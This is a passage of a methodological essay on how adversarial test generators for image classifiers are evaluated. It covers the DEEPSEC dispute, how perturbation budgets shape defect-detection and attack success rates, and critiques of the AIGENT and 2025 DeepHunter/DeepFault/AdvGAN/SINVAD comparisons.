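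One experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the search. Duan and colleagues replaced the Bayesian optimisation with random choices and kept the budget and the method of marking regions the same. On ResNet18, the number of failures fell from 5,264.6 to 263.2 and the share of seeds with a failure fell from 100% to 5%, while the average similarity to the seed barely changed (0.93 and 0.91). The drop looks like strong evidence that the guidance matters, but it would be unwise to rely on its exact size until someone repeats the experiment. On all six networks, the count for random search is 5.0% of the count for the full tool, to the last printed digit, and separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so closely.

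### The DEEPSEC dispute

Security researchers had argued over the same problems in 2019, after Ling and colleagues released DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing 16 attacks and 13 defended models through one interface. Ling and colleagues warned that the misclassification rate alone is not enough to judge an attack, and their platform also calculated several other measures. The dispute was mostly about how they had produced and averaged the rates.

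In February 2019, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, posted a series of complaints on DEEPSEC's GitHub page. One of them, *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (Carlini, 2019), examined two related attacks on CIFAR-10. LLC takes a single step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many smaller steps. DEEPSEC altered pictures to attack an undefended network, kept the ones that fooled it, and tested defended networks on them. The following figures are for a network trained to resist PGD.

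| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Altered pictures that fooled the undefended network | 134 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that also fooled the defended network | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| The same number as a share of all 1,000 | 5.2% | 16.3% |

The rates of 38.8% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC don't show that LLC is the stronger attack, because LLC's figure covers only the 134 pictures on which it had already fooled the undefended network. LLC had about 52 successes against the defended network, while ILLC had 163. Nobody had tested the other 866 LLC pictures on the defended network. At least 111 of them would have had to fool it for LLC to match ILLC, although all 866 had failed against the undefended network. Across the table, LLC appeared stronger than ILLC on every model but one, often by over 20 percentage points.

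DEEPSEC's maintainer replied that the table was not meant to rank attacks. Another part of the paper compared all attacks on the same network with the same pictures, and there LLC was clearly the weaker of the two. The disputed table measured how well defences withstood pictures that had already fooled an undefended network, so subtracting its accuracies from 100% did not give an attack success rate. Carlini agreed that this was the correct reading, but expected people to cite the table as proof that LLC was stronger against defended models. The reply answers the charge that the numbers were wrong, but readers could still misread the table because it was the only one that tested both attacks against defended networks.

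A second thread, Carlini's *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), concerned replaying old pictures. An attacker who knows about a defence can design new pictures against it, so a defence that stops replayed pictures may still be weak. The maintainer answered that the paper had stated early on that its attackers were unaware of any defence. The maintainer added that the strength of a tailored attack depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best possible. The last point is fair and applies to any measured success rate. Carlini replied that the paper should repeat the restriction wherever it drew general conclusions, and reported that a conference speaker had already quoted the paper to argue that defences work against attackers with full access.

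The two sides disagreed more deeply about averages. In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*, Carlini (2019) argued that only the strongest attack matters, since a real attacker would choose it. The maintainer replied that an average can capture differences in degree, just as people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP although neither is safe from every attack. Carlini accepted that security comes in degrees but wanted to measure it by accuracy under the worst attack. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031, this accuracy was about 45% for the defence of Mądry and colleagues and 9% for PixelDefend.

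An average over attacks could describe practical security if it weighted each attack by how often real attackers use it, but DEEPSEC's average did not. Carlini (2019) explained in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that an average robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (L-infinity 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%) and then a random attack designed for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. Averaging over different norms also combines perturbation limits that have no common unit.

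Carlini also criticized DEEPSEC for giving no error bars, an omission that matters for almost any comparison of rates. He ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If two equally strong attacks both varied this much, single runs of them would differ by more than 19 points about one time in 20. Drawing a new random sample of 1,000 pictures for each run would explain a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Basic FGSM also has no random element, so most of the variation must have come from something else in the setup.

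Mistakes in the code may have mattered even more. Carlini rewrote FGSM and reached 66% on DEEPSEC's own MNIST network, where DEEPSEC had reported 30.4% with the same limit. For JSMA, an attack that changes a few chosen pixels, DEEPSEC reported 76%, while the official code reached 95%. Repeating a faulty attack many times would make its average more precise without correcting the error. Carlini also objected that some of the permitted changes were far too large to be meaningful.

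Later benchmarks were designed to avoid these problems. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used the defenders' original code and trained networks, and replaced single averages with curves. *AttackBench* (2024) noted that DEEPSEC had no measure for ranking attacks, and introduced one that combines an attack's effectiveness with its efficiency. Cinà, Pintor and Demetrio (2025) found that researchers still enforced computing budgets inconsistently, and that public libraries often contained rewritten attacks nobody had checked against the originals.

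## How perturbation size changes the rates

A generator can turn a seed into a failure only if the nearest picture on which the network fails lies within its perturbation budget. A larger budget can therefore allow failures that a smaller one rules out, so a generator with a larger budget can score higher on both rates even if it searches less well.

### The smallest change that causes a failure

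For each seed, let d be the size of the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong output. This size depends on the network, the seed and the norm, but not on the generator. No generator can make the network fail on that seed with a change smaller than d, and a perfect generator would always succeed with a change of size d.

Computing d exactly for a large neural network is usually impractical, but for a linear classifier it takes only a few lines. A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds a constant b, and chooses the label by the sign of the result:

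f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The seed's margin, m, is the distance of this score from zero. A generator has to move the score by m to change the label.

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The generator does best to change every pixel by the full ε, up or down, whichever moves the score towards zero. The score then moves by ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights, written ||w||₁. The score reaches zero when ε × ||w||₁ equals m, which gives

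smallest L-infinity change = m / ||w||₁

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the generator does best to change each pixel in proportion to its weight. A change of length ε then moves the score by ε × ||w||₂, where ||w||₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights, so

smallest L2 change = m / ||w||₂

Strictly, these changes bring the score to exactly zero, and a slightly larger change flips the label. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves both formulas as cases of one general rule. With more than two labels, a flat boundary separates the seed's label from each rival label. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that the smallest L2 change goes straight to the nearest of these boundaries.

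For example, if a digit image has 784 pixels, the weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 0.784, then ||w||₁ is 7.84 and the smallest L-infinity change is 0.1. Since ||w||₂ is 0.28, the smallest L2 change is 2.8. Both changes produce the same picture, with every pixel changed by 0.1. If the weights differed in size, the two norms would lead to different pictures, because the smallest L2 change would alter pixels with larger weights more.

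For a given linear classifier, switching between the two norms multiplies every seed's distance to the decision boundary by the same factor, so a seed that is easier to break in one norm is also easier to break in the other. This does not hold for neural networks in general, because their boundaries curve.

### A rate is one point on a curve

A perfect generator finds a failure for a seed whenever the budget is at least d. Its defect detection rate at budget ε is therefore

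DDR(ε) = share of seeds with d ≤ ε

Raising ε can add seeds to this share but cannot remove any, so the DDR can only rise or stay level. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed studying a network through the whole curve instead of a single value of ε. Risse and colleagues describe the curve as the distribution of the shortest distances between the pictures and the network's decision boundaries. If the seeds include pictures that the network already gets wrong, those pictures have a distance of zero and the curve starts at the network's ordinary error rate.

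A real generator often misses the smallest change that causes a failure and finds a larger one, or none, so its curve of rate against perturbation size lies on or below that of a perfect generator. A better search raises the whole curve, while a larger perturbation budget only gives the rate at a point further along the same curve. Readers can't tell from a single published rate how much is due to the search and how much to the budget.

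Suppose five seeds have smallest distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. Generator A finds changes of exactly these sizes. Generator B always needs a change twice as large, so its distances are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32.

| Budget | DDR of generator A | DDR of generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% |
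| 0.35 | 100% | 100% |

Generator A needs only half as large a change as generator B on every seed. But if one paper tests A with a budget of 0.03 and another tests B with 0.1, the published rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, which makes B look better. With a budget of 0.1, A would have scored 80%. At 0.35, both score 100%.

Attack success rates can also differ greatly between perturbation budgets used in practice. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 network, JEM-0, with two L-infinity limits. The network classified 92.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 42.6% with a limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) and to 6.4% with 8/255. Doubling the limit therefore raised the attack success rate from 54% to 93% of the pictures the network had originally classified correctly.

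Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one perturbation budget. The choice of budget can change which of two networks looks stronger. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 1/255, a network trained on attacked images had an error rate of 38%, against 43% for one trained with a different defence. At 8/255, the first network's error rate was 92% and the second's was 73%. The ranking of generators can also change with the budget, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found for two attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*.

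### More failures without any search

The attack success rate usually rises with the size of the changes too, even for a generator that does not search at all. Take the linear classifier again and add random noise to every pixel, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The score moves by a random amount whose standard deviation is σ × ||w||₂. It follows that

chance of a failure = Φ(−d / σ)

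where d is the seed's smallest L2 change and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula ignores the upper and lower limits on brightness. The table assumes that d is 0.2 for every seed and that the generator makes 20 noisy copies of each.

| Noise per pixel (σ) | Expected ASR | Expected DDR after 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 37% |
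| 0.2 | 15.9% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 30.9% | 99.9% |

Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the attack success rate by seven and raises the defect detection rate from 37% to 97%. The method is the same in every row of the table. It is a poor method because, on a 784-pixel picture, noise of 0.1 per pixel has an L2 length of about 2.8, which is 14 times the change that a perfect generator would need.

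Giving two generators the same number of attempts therefore does not make a comparison fair if one of them is allowed to make larger changes. For this linear classifier, the ASR of random noise cannot exceed 50%, because half of all random changes push the score away from the boundary. The DDR has no such ceiling, because a seed needs only one successful attempt to count.

### Filling the budget or shrinking the change

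*AttackBench* divides attacks into two families by how they treat the perturbation budget. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, look for the input that causes the greatest error within a given ε. Minimum-distance attacks, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest change that causes any error.

Suppose C is a perfect fixed-budget generator with a limit of 0.1, and it starts from the same five seeds as A. It succeeds on four of them, as A does at that budget, so the two have the same DDR at 0.1. C only has to keep its changes within the limit, so all four may have a size of 0.1, while A's average 0.0375. DDR at 0.1 doesn't measure how far A shrinks changes that already work, but ranking the two by average distance would be unfair because C isn't designed to make its changes small.

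Without a limit on perturbation size, the success rate of a minimum-distance generator is almost useless for judging its quality, and A and B both reach 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance instead of the success rate for unlimited attacks, since these should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the picture into a real example of another class.

*AttackBench* shows that a success rate measured with no limit on perturbation size can reveal little. The next table gives its results for CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm. "Optimality" is a score that reaches 100% only if an attack always matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks tested. The last attack in the table is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and tries several target labels.

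| Attack | Success rate without a limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 100% | 97.6% |

The success rates lie within 2.4 points of each other, while the optimality scores differ by up to 51 points. DeepFool has a slightly higher success rate than FGSM but needs larger changes, even though it is the one designed to make them small. (These are the results of the weakest implementation of DeepFool that the benchmark lists for this norm, so they may say as much about the code as about the method.)

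The average distance can also mislead if it covers only the successes. With a budget of 0.03, generator A succeeds on its two easiest seeds, and its average distance is 0.015. With no limit, it succeeds on all five, and the average rises to 0.062. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that the first run was better. The median avoids this problem if seeds without a success count as infinitely far away. It is then the smallest budget at which the generator succeeds on at least half of the seeds, which is 0.04 for A and 0.08 for B.

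Researchers can also use a fixed-budget generator to look for small changes by running it on each seed with different budgets. Carlini and colleagues suggest choosing the budgets by binary search. For a seed whose smallest distance is 0.02, a perfect fixed-budget generator succeeds at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 but fails at 0.0125 and 0.01875. These five runs show that the distance is between 0.01875 and 0.025. *AttackBench* used a similar search and counted the extra queries against each attack's allowance. With this search, Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack, tied for first place on CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm with an attack built to minimise distance.

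Some tools combine both aims. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSearch, which first looks for any failure within an L-infinity limit and then tries to reduce the size of the change. AutoAttack combines fixed-budget attacks with one minimum-distance attack, FAB. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested networks with a random element, because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small variation in the network is likely to undo the failure. A tester who wants repeatable failures may therefore prefer a change larger than the minimum.

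### When the budget is too large

A larger perturbation budget produces more failures, but beyond some size those failures are no longer evidence of a defect in the network. The clearest limit is half the pixel range. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets a generator turn any seed image solid grey by setting every pixel to 0.5.

A generator that turned every seed into the same grey square would score very well. The network gives the square some label, say 8, so every seed that is not an 8 counts as a failure. With ten equally common classes and one output per seed, the DDR and the ASR would both be 90%, and with 1,000 classes they would be 99.9%. The generator would reach these rates without searching, and nobody could say what the square's correct label was.

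Carlini raised this objection to DEEPSEC's limits of 0.5 and 0.6. With a limit of 0.6, any pixel can be changed to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its original value, which is enough to draw a faint version of any other picture. Carlini also noticed that an attacker in the DEEPSEC results was less likely to succeed on MNIST with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2. A perfect attacker could not do worse with the larger limit, since every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6. A success rate that falls as the limit grows is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the attack or the experiment.

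Labels usually become doubtful well before 0.5, and how soon depends on the pictures. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Risse and colleagues more systematically measured the distances between real pictures with different labels. The table gives the smallest such distance in three datasets.

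| Dataset | Smallest L-infinity distance between classes | Smallest L2 distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.88 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 |

An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is modest for MNIST, where it brings no digit close to a real digit of another class. For the traffic signs, the same budget is larger than the distance between two real photographs of different signs, so a failure at that distance might be a correct reading of a different sign.

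Even a perfect network can have a DDR above zero once the perturbation budget reaches half of these distances. The picture midway between two CIFAR-10 photographs with different labels that differ by 0.27 is within 0.135 of both. A generator with that budget could reach it from either seed, and any label the network gave it would count as a failure for at least one of them. Staying below these distances does not guarantee that labels remain correct, since a picture can become ambiguous long before it matches another one in the dataset.

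### AIGENT's comparison table

These problems appear in a 2022 comparison by Khan and colleagues. They tested AIGENT, the tool that derives a change to the picture from a change to the network's weights, against several attacks on small, fully connected networks, and concluded that it was significantly more effective than earlier techniques. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for AIGENT and AutoAttack. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

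| | AIGENT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 100% | 57.6% |
| Largest change to any value | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| How much of the picture changed | 12 of 3,072 colour values | 588 of 1,024 pixels |
| Greatest possible L2 change | 1.73 | 1.30 |

AIGENT's change is about 16 times as large as AutoAttack's in the L-infinity norm. A change that large could turn every picture grey if applied to every pixel. But AIGENT changed at most 12 pixels, while AutoAttack changed 588, so AutoAttack's change is at least 49 times as large in the L0 norm.

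Either tool could have made the larger change as measured by the L2 norm. If k values change by at most c each, the L2 norm of the change is at most c × √k. For AIGENT, this limit is 0.5 × √12 = 1.73. Each of AutoAttack's 588 pixels has three colour values, so up to 1,764 values may have changed, and the limit is 0.031 × √1,764 = 1.30. The actual changes could be smaller than these limits, which are only rough if the figures in the table are averages.

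The two tools therefore solved different problems. AIGENT made strong changes to very few values, while AutoAttack made faint changes to more than half of the picture, so AIGENT's win can't be explained simply by larger changes or described as a win despite smaller ones. A person could probably still recognise the object in both cases. But under an L-infinity limit of 0.5, AutoAttack would very likely have come close to 100% as well, since even replacing every picture with solid grey would fool the network on about nine in ten. Under a limit of 0.031, AIGENT's rate would presumably have fallen sharply, because 12 changes that small can hardly affect the network's output.

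Attacks built for one norm often do poorly in another. Zhang and colleagues limited DeepSearch to the L-infinity norm because they considered it unrealistic to develop an attack that performs best in every norm. In the *AttackBench* results for CIFAR-10, the PDPGD attack ranks first in the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) with an optimality of 93.2%, but its optimality in the L0 norm is only 39.3%. Comparing tools in a single norm therefore favours those designed for that norm, even if all tools have the same budget.

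AIGENT's results on MNIST are easier to interpret because they compare the tool with itself. Khan and colleagues report a rate of 72% with an L2 distance of 1.82, and 91.4% with a distance of 4.1. An L2 distance of 1.82 is equivalent to switching about three pixels from black to white (1.82² is 3.3), and 4.1 to switching about 17. The higher rate came with much larger changes, as one would expect if both results were on the same curve of rate against distance.

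This is not a controlled test of the budget, because distance here is a result of the run and not a limit set in advance. Adding harder seeds to the successes also raises the average distance, as it did for generator A. Still, the distances explain the two rates more simply than a better search by the second version of AIGENT would. The larger distance also exceeds 3.03, the smallest L2 distance that Risse and colleagues found between MNIST digits of different classes. The L2 distance alone therefore can't rule out that AIGENT turned one digit into another, although 17 scattered dots rarely do that.

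### An implausible result on ImageNet

In the ImageNet part of the table, FGSM scores 97% and AutoAttack 42.31%, although AutoAttack would normally be expected to score higher. The stated L-infinity bound is 0.1 for both attacks, so a difference in the stated bounds cannot explain the gap.

FGSM takes a single step. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a success if any of them works. One of them, a version of PGD, begins with a step of twice the perturbation limit and then moves the picture back inside the limit. If it starts from the unaltered seed, this produces exactly the picture that FGSM would have made. AutoAttack should therefore do at least about as well as FGSM on the same network. Carlini and colleagues list this as a basic check, because an attack with many steps that does worse than a single-step attack is often faulty.

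Other results for AutoAttack also make 42.31% look low. Croce and Hein ran it with a limit of 4/255, less than a sixth of 0.1, on an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks. The network's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 27.6%, so AutoAttack fooled it on 56% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 figure of 57.6% is also surprisingly low, given that Risse and colleagues needed only ordinary PGD to bring the error rate of a small, undefended network to 100% at 8/255, almost the same limit as AutoAttack's 0.031.

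There are several possible explanations:

- **Counting.** The two rates may treat pictures that the network already misclassified differently. If AutoAttack skipped those pictures but they stayed in the denominator, 42.31% might mean that it fooled the network on every picture it attacked, while FGSM's 97% could include the network's original errors.
- **Pixel scale.** A bound of 0.1 is large if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and tiny if it runs from 0 to 255. Wu and colleagues, for example, used the first scale for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet. If the two attacks received their pictures on different scales, the same stated bound would have allowed very different changes.
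- **Implementation.** On ImageNet, *AttackBench* found an L-infinity optimality of 97% for one library's version of Auto-PGD and 39.1% for the original code. The two versions used different loss functions by default.

Counting seems the most likely of the three explanations because it could account for both of AutoAttack's low scores, but the published rates do not prove it. A researcher could test all three by running both attacks on the same correctly classified pictures, measuring the changes in the saved files, and checking whether AutoAttack missed any picture on which FGSM succeeded. Until someone does this, the ImageNet row is poor evidence about which attack is stronger.

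### Reporting distances beside the rate

Khan and colleagues argue for reporting the rate together with several distances, a measure of how natural the pictures look, and a measure of how varied the network's wrong answers are. They measure naturalness with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistical features of the generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. They measure variety with the Pielou score, which is 0 if the network gives all the failures the same label and 1 if its answers are spread evenly over the possible labels.

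There is a strong case for reporting several distances, as the paper's own table illustrates. A reader who saw only the L-infinity figures would conclude that AIGENT made far larger changes than AutoAttack, and one who saw only the number of changed pixels would conclude the reverse. FID adds some information about naturalness, which the norms miss. But it is calculated over a whole set of pictures, so a set can have a good FID even if some of its pictures are badly distorted.

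These extra figures, like the similarity scores in the BayesWarp evaluation, describe changes the tools already made, so they cannot show how AIGENT and AutoAttack would have scored under the same limit.

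## Four generators compared in 2025: DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD

In April 2025 Mzoughi and colleagues published a comparison of four generators that gives the defect detection rate, attack success rate and average perturbation magnitude for each. They set no common limit on the size of the changes, so each tool altered images by as much as its default settings produced. The study is also a chapter of the first author's master's thesis, *Building Robust Deep Learning Models for Visual Perception Tasks* (Mzoughi, 2025), completed a month earlier.

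### How the comparison worked

The researchers tested three network-dataset pairs. LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, classified MNIST digits. VGG16, which has 16 layers, classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the more recent EfficientNetB3 classified ImageNet photographs of 300 by 300 pixels. For each pair, they drew ten non-overlapping groups of 100 correctly classified pictures and treated each group as a separate experiment.

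Besides the two rates, the comparison covered perturbation magnitude, execution time and LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. LPIPS passes both pictures through an image classifier, here AlexNet, and compares the resulting features. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean the pictures look less alike.

Mzoughi and colleagues ran all four tools with their default settings because, they say, a tool's performance can vary with its parameters. They leave the effect of other settings to future work. Using defaults stops researchers from tuning one tool more carefully than another, and most people who download a tool will use them. But the defaults were chosen for particular networks, and they also set how much a tool may change an image.

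DeepHunter can follow any of six coverage criteria, and DeepFault can rank neurons by any of three suspiciousness measures. The researchers ran every variant and averaged the results, which can hide large differences between variants. When Xie and colleagues tested DeepHunter on a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, it found about 2,200 distinct failures when guided by plain neuron coverage and 8,500 when guided by another criterion. On a second CIFAR-10 network, the counts were zero and 7,900.

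The researchers used a Wilcoxon test, which compares results by rank, and the Vargha-Delaney effect size to check whether the differences between tools could be due to chance. The effect size estimates how likely a randomly chosen result from one tool is to exceed one from another, so 0.5 means no difference. The researchers reported significant differences, with large effects in most cases. These tests account for chance variation between groups of seeds but do not correct for one tool making larger changes than another.

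| Dataset | Tool | DDR | ASR | Average magnitude | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.24% | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.00% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 3.83 | 0.12 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 9.41 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.04% | 5.97% | 4.47 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 7.85 | 0.61 |
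| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 5.34 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 28.75 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.27% | 12.26 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 5.79 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100.0% | 100.0% | Infinite | 0.94 |

### Larger changes, higher rates?

On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter has the lowest DDR of the three tools that alter pixels, followed by AdvGAN and then DeepFault. The average magnitude of their changes rises in the same order, from 4.47 to 5.34 to 7.85. On MNIST, the tools that make larger changes also succeed more often. DeepFault barely changes the digits and fools the network on 1% of them, while AdvGAN makes the largest changes of the three and succeeds on 99.1%.

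SINVAD does not fit the pattern on either dataset. On CIFAR-10 it makes by far the largest changes but has the lowest DDR. On MNIST its changes are more than twice as large as AdvGAN's, yet AdvGAN's DDR is ten points higher. The pattern is also weaker on ImageNet, where DeepFault outperforms DeepHunter with changes less than half as large.

Across the four tools, the rank correlation between DDR and magnitude is 0.8 on MNIST and −0.2 on CIFAR-10. A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and −1 means one reverses the other. With only four tools, a correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance one time in six. Leaving out SINVAD makes the agreement perfect on both datasets, but that choice was made after seeing the results.

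The table therefore can't prove that larger changes caused the higher rates. The tools also differ in how they search, how many pictures they make and which kinds of change they allow. The average magnitude covers all generated pictures, not only the failures. About 94% of DeepHunter's CIFAR-10 pictures didn't fool the network, so its average of 4.47 mostly describes unsuccessful attempts. Still, allowing larger changes is known to make more failures possible, and DeepFault's changes on CIFAR-10 were almost 50% larger than AdvGAN's, so its lead there is weak evidence of a better search.

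The comparison is more informative when the winner also makes the smaller changes, as AdvGAN does against SINVAD on MNIST. Its lead can't be due to a larger average magnitude, and its LPIPS score is also better. But SINVAD isn't designed to stay close to its seed. Kang and colleagues built it because they doubted the value of failures caused by changing a few pixels, which may never occur in practice and give little idea of what to repair. They would judge SINVAD by whether its images look like plausible digits, and a plausible digit can differ greatly from the seed.

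Mzoughi and colleagues attribute DeepHunter's moderate results on MNIST to its small perturbations, and say the same limitation makes it less effective as the datasets become more complex. Their figures don't support the second claim. On ImageNet, DeepHunter has the largest finite perturbation magnitude of the four generators, more than nine times that of AdvGAN, which has almost the same DDR.

Xie and colleagues expected a trade-off when they designed DeepHunter. They wrote that very small mutations leave a picture meaningful but rarely expose a failure, while very large ones expose more failures, which are also more likely to be meaningless. The default limits of each of the four tools reflect a different choice by its designers about this trade-off.

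### What the magnitude measures

The paper describes magnitude as the mean L2 norm of the difference between the original and the altered picture. The printed formula is different:

magnitude = (1/N) × (‖change to pixel 1‖ + … + ‖change to pixel N‖)

Here N is the number of pixels. For a greyscale picture, the norm of a single pixel's change is its absolute value, so the formula gives the average absolute change per pixel. The description instead suggests the Euclidean length of the whole change, averaged over the pictures.

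The average change and the L2 norm can differ greatly. If a tool brightens every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, the average change is 0.1 but the L2 norm is 2.8. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the printed formula cannot give more than 1 for a greyscale picture, but three of the four MNIST magnitudes are above 2. So the researchers either computed the L2 norm or used the formula with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

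The tools' designers published limits that can serve as a check. For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues limited AdvGAN's perturbations to an L-infinity bound of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and Eniser and colleagues limited DeepFault's to 10% of the brightness range. Each bound implies a maximum magnitude under either reading.

| Tool on CIFAR-10 | Recorded magnitude | Greatest possible L2 norm, scale 0 to 1 | Greatest possible average per pixel, scale 0 to 255 |
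|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 5.34 | 1.74 | 13.9 |
| DeepFault | 7.85 | 5.54 | 44.2 |

The recorded values fit the average per pixel but are too large to be L2 norms within the published bounds. This suggests that they were calculated with the printed formula, but they could still be L2 norms if the default code allows larger changes than the papers describe. Measuring the generated pictures again with one stated norm and scale would settle the question.

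The choice matters most for SINVAD on CIFAR-10. If 28.75 is an L2 norm on the 0 to 1 scale, SINVAD's pictures were on average further from their seeds than a solid mid-grey square, which is at most 27.7 from any CIFAR-10 picture, and failures that far from the seed would mean very little. If 28.75 is an average per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, it is only 6.5% of the largest possible change, and the pictures might be just blurry copies of their seeds with some alterations.

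Part of SINVAD's magnitude probably comes from its autoencoder, because the rebuilt picture would differ somewhat from the seed even if the search changed nothing. DeepHunter's magnitude has a similar problem because the tool can shift and rotate pictures. If a vertical white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel sideways, 40 pixels change completely and the L2 norm of the change is 6.3, although nobody would read the line differently. DeepHunter doesn't count such moves against its own limit, but the 2025 study includes them in the magnitude.

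### Pictures of different sizes

Because the formula is uncertain, it is unsafe to compare magnitudes across datasets. An L2 norm, unlike an average, grows with the number of values in a picture. An MNIST digit has 784 values, a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, and a colour ImageNet photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.28 on MNIST, 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on ImageNet.

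DeepHunter's recorded magnitude rises from 2.50 on MNIST to 12.26 on ImageNet, but whether it became more aggressive depends on what the magnitude measures. If these are averages, DeepHunter changed each pixel almost five times as much on ImageNet. If they are L2 norms, the typical change to each value (the norm divided by the square root of the number of values) fell to roughly a quarter, from 0.089 to 0.024.

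AdvGAN's magnitude falls from 3.83 on MNIST to 1.28 on ImageNet. The typical change to each value therefore falls to a third if the magnitude is an average, or to less than a fiftieth if it is an L2 norm. Either way, AdvGAN made much smaller changes on ImageNet, where its DDR was 32.0%, down from 99.1% on MNIST, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the greater complexity of the pictures.

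Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that AdvGAN struggles to scale to complex, high-resolution data and suggest improving its architecture. The tool's original evaluation gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Xiao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network with 100 pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and reached a success rate of 100% with an L-infinity bound of 0.01. They also made the network return a chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error. The test was small and used a different network from the 2025 study, but it shows that AdvGAN can succeed on pictures of this size. The 2025 result may be due more to the settings or the adaptation than to the method.

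### DeepFault's 1% on MNIST

DeepFault on MNIST has the lowest DDR in the study. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that its way of finding suspicious neurons doesn't suit the simple features of handwritten digits. Yet Eniser and colleagues designed the tool for two datasets, one of them handwritten digits. They found that when it targeted one suspicious neuron, the accuracy of their three digit-recognition networks fell to between 10% and 50% on altered pictures that had all been classified correctly before the changes.

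A simpler explanation is that DeepFault barely changed the images in the 2025 comparison. In the original experiments, its changes had an average L2 norm of about 2.0 and averaged about 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2025 magnitude of 0.13 is about a fifteenth of the original if it is an L2 norm, and about a hundredth if it is a per-pixel average on a scale from 0 to 255.

Such a collapse is plausible given how DeepFault computes its changes. For each pixel, it takes the average gradient of the suspicious neurons, adjusts it by a step size, and adds the result to the picture once. Unlike FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, DeepFault uses its value, and gradients can be many times smaller in one network than in another.

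Eniser and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to tune DeepFault's step size for their models, choosing 1 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. Their MNIST networks were small and fully connected, with between about 19,000 and 27,000 trainable weights, whereas LeNet-5 is convolutional. A step size that worked well on the original networks may have almost no effect on LeNet-5, in which case keeping the default would put DeepFault at a disadvantage.

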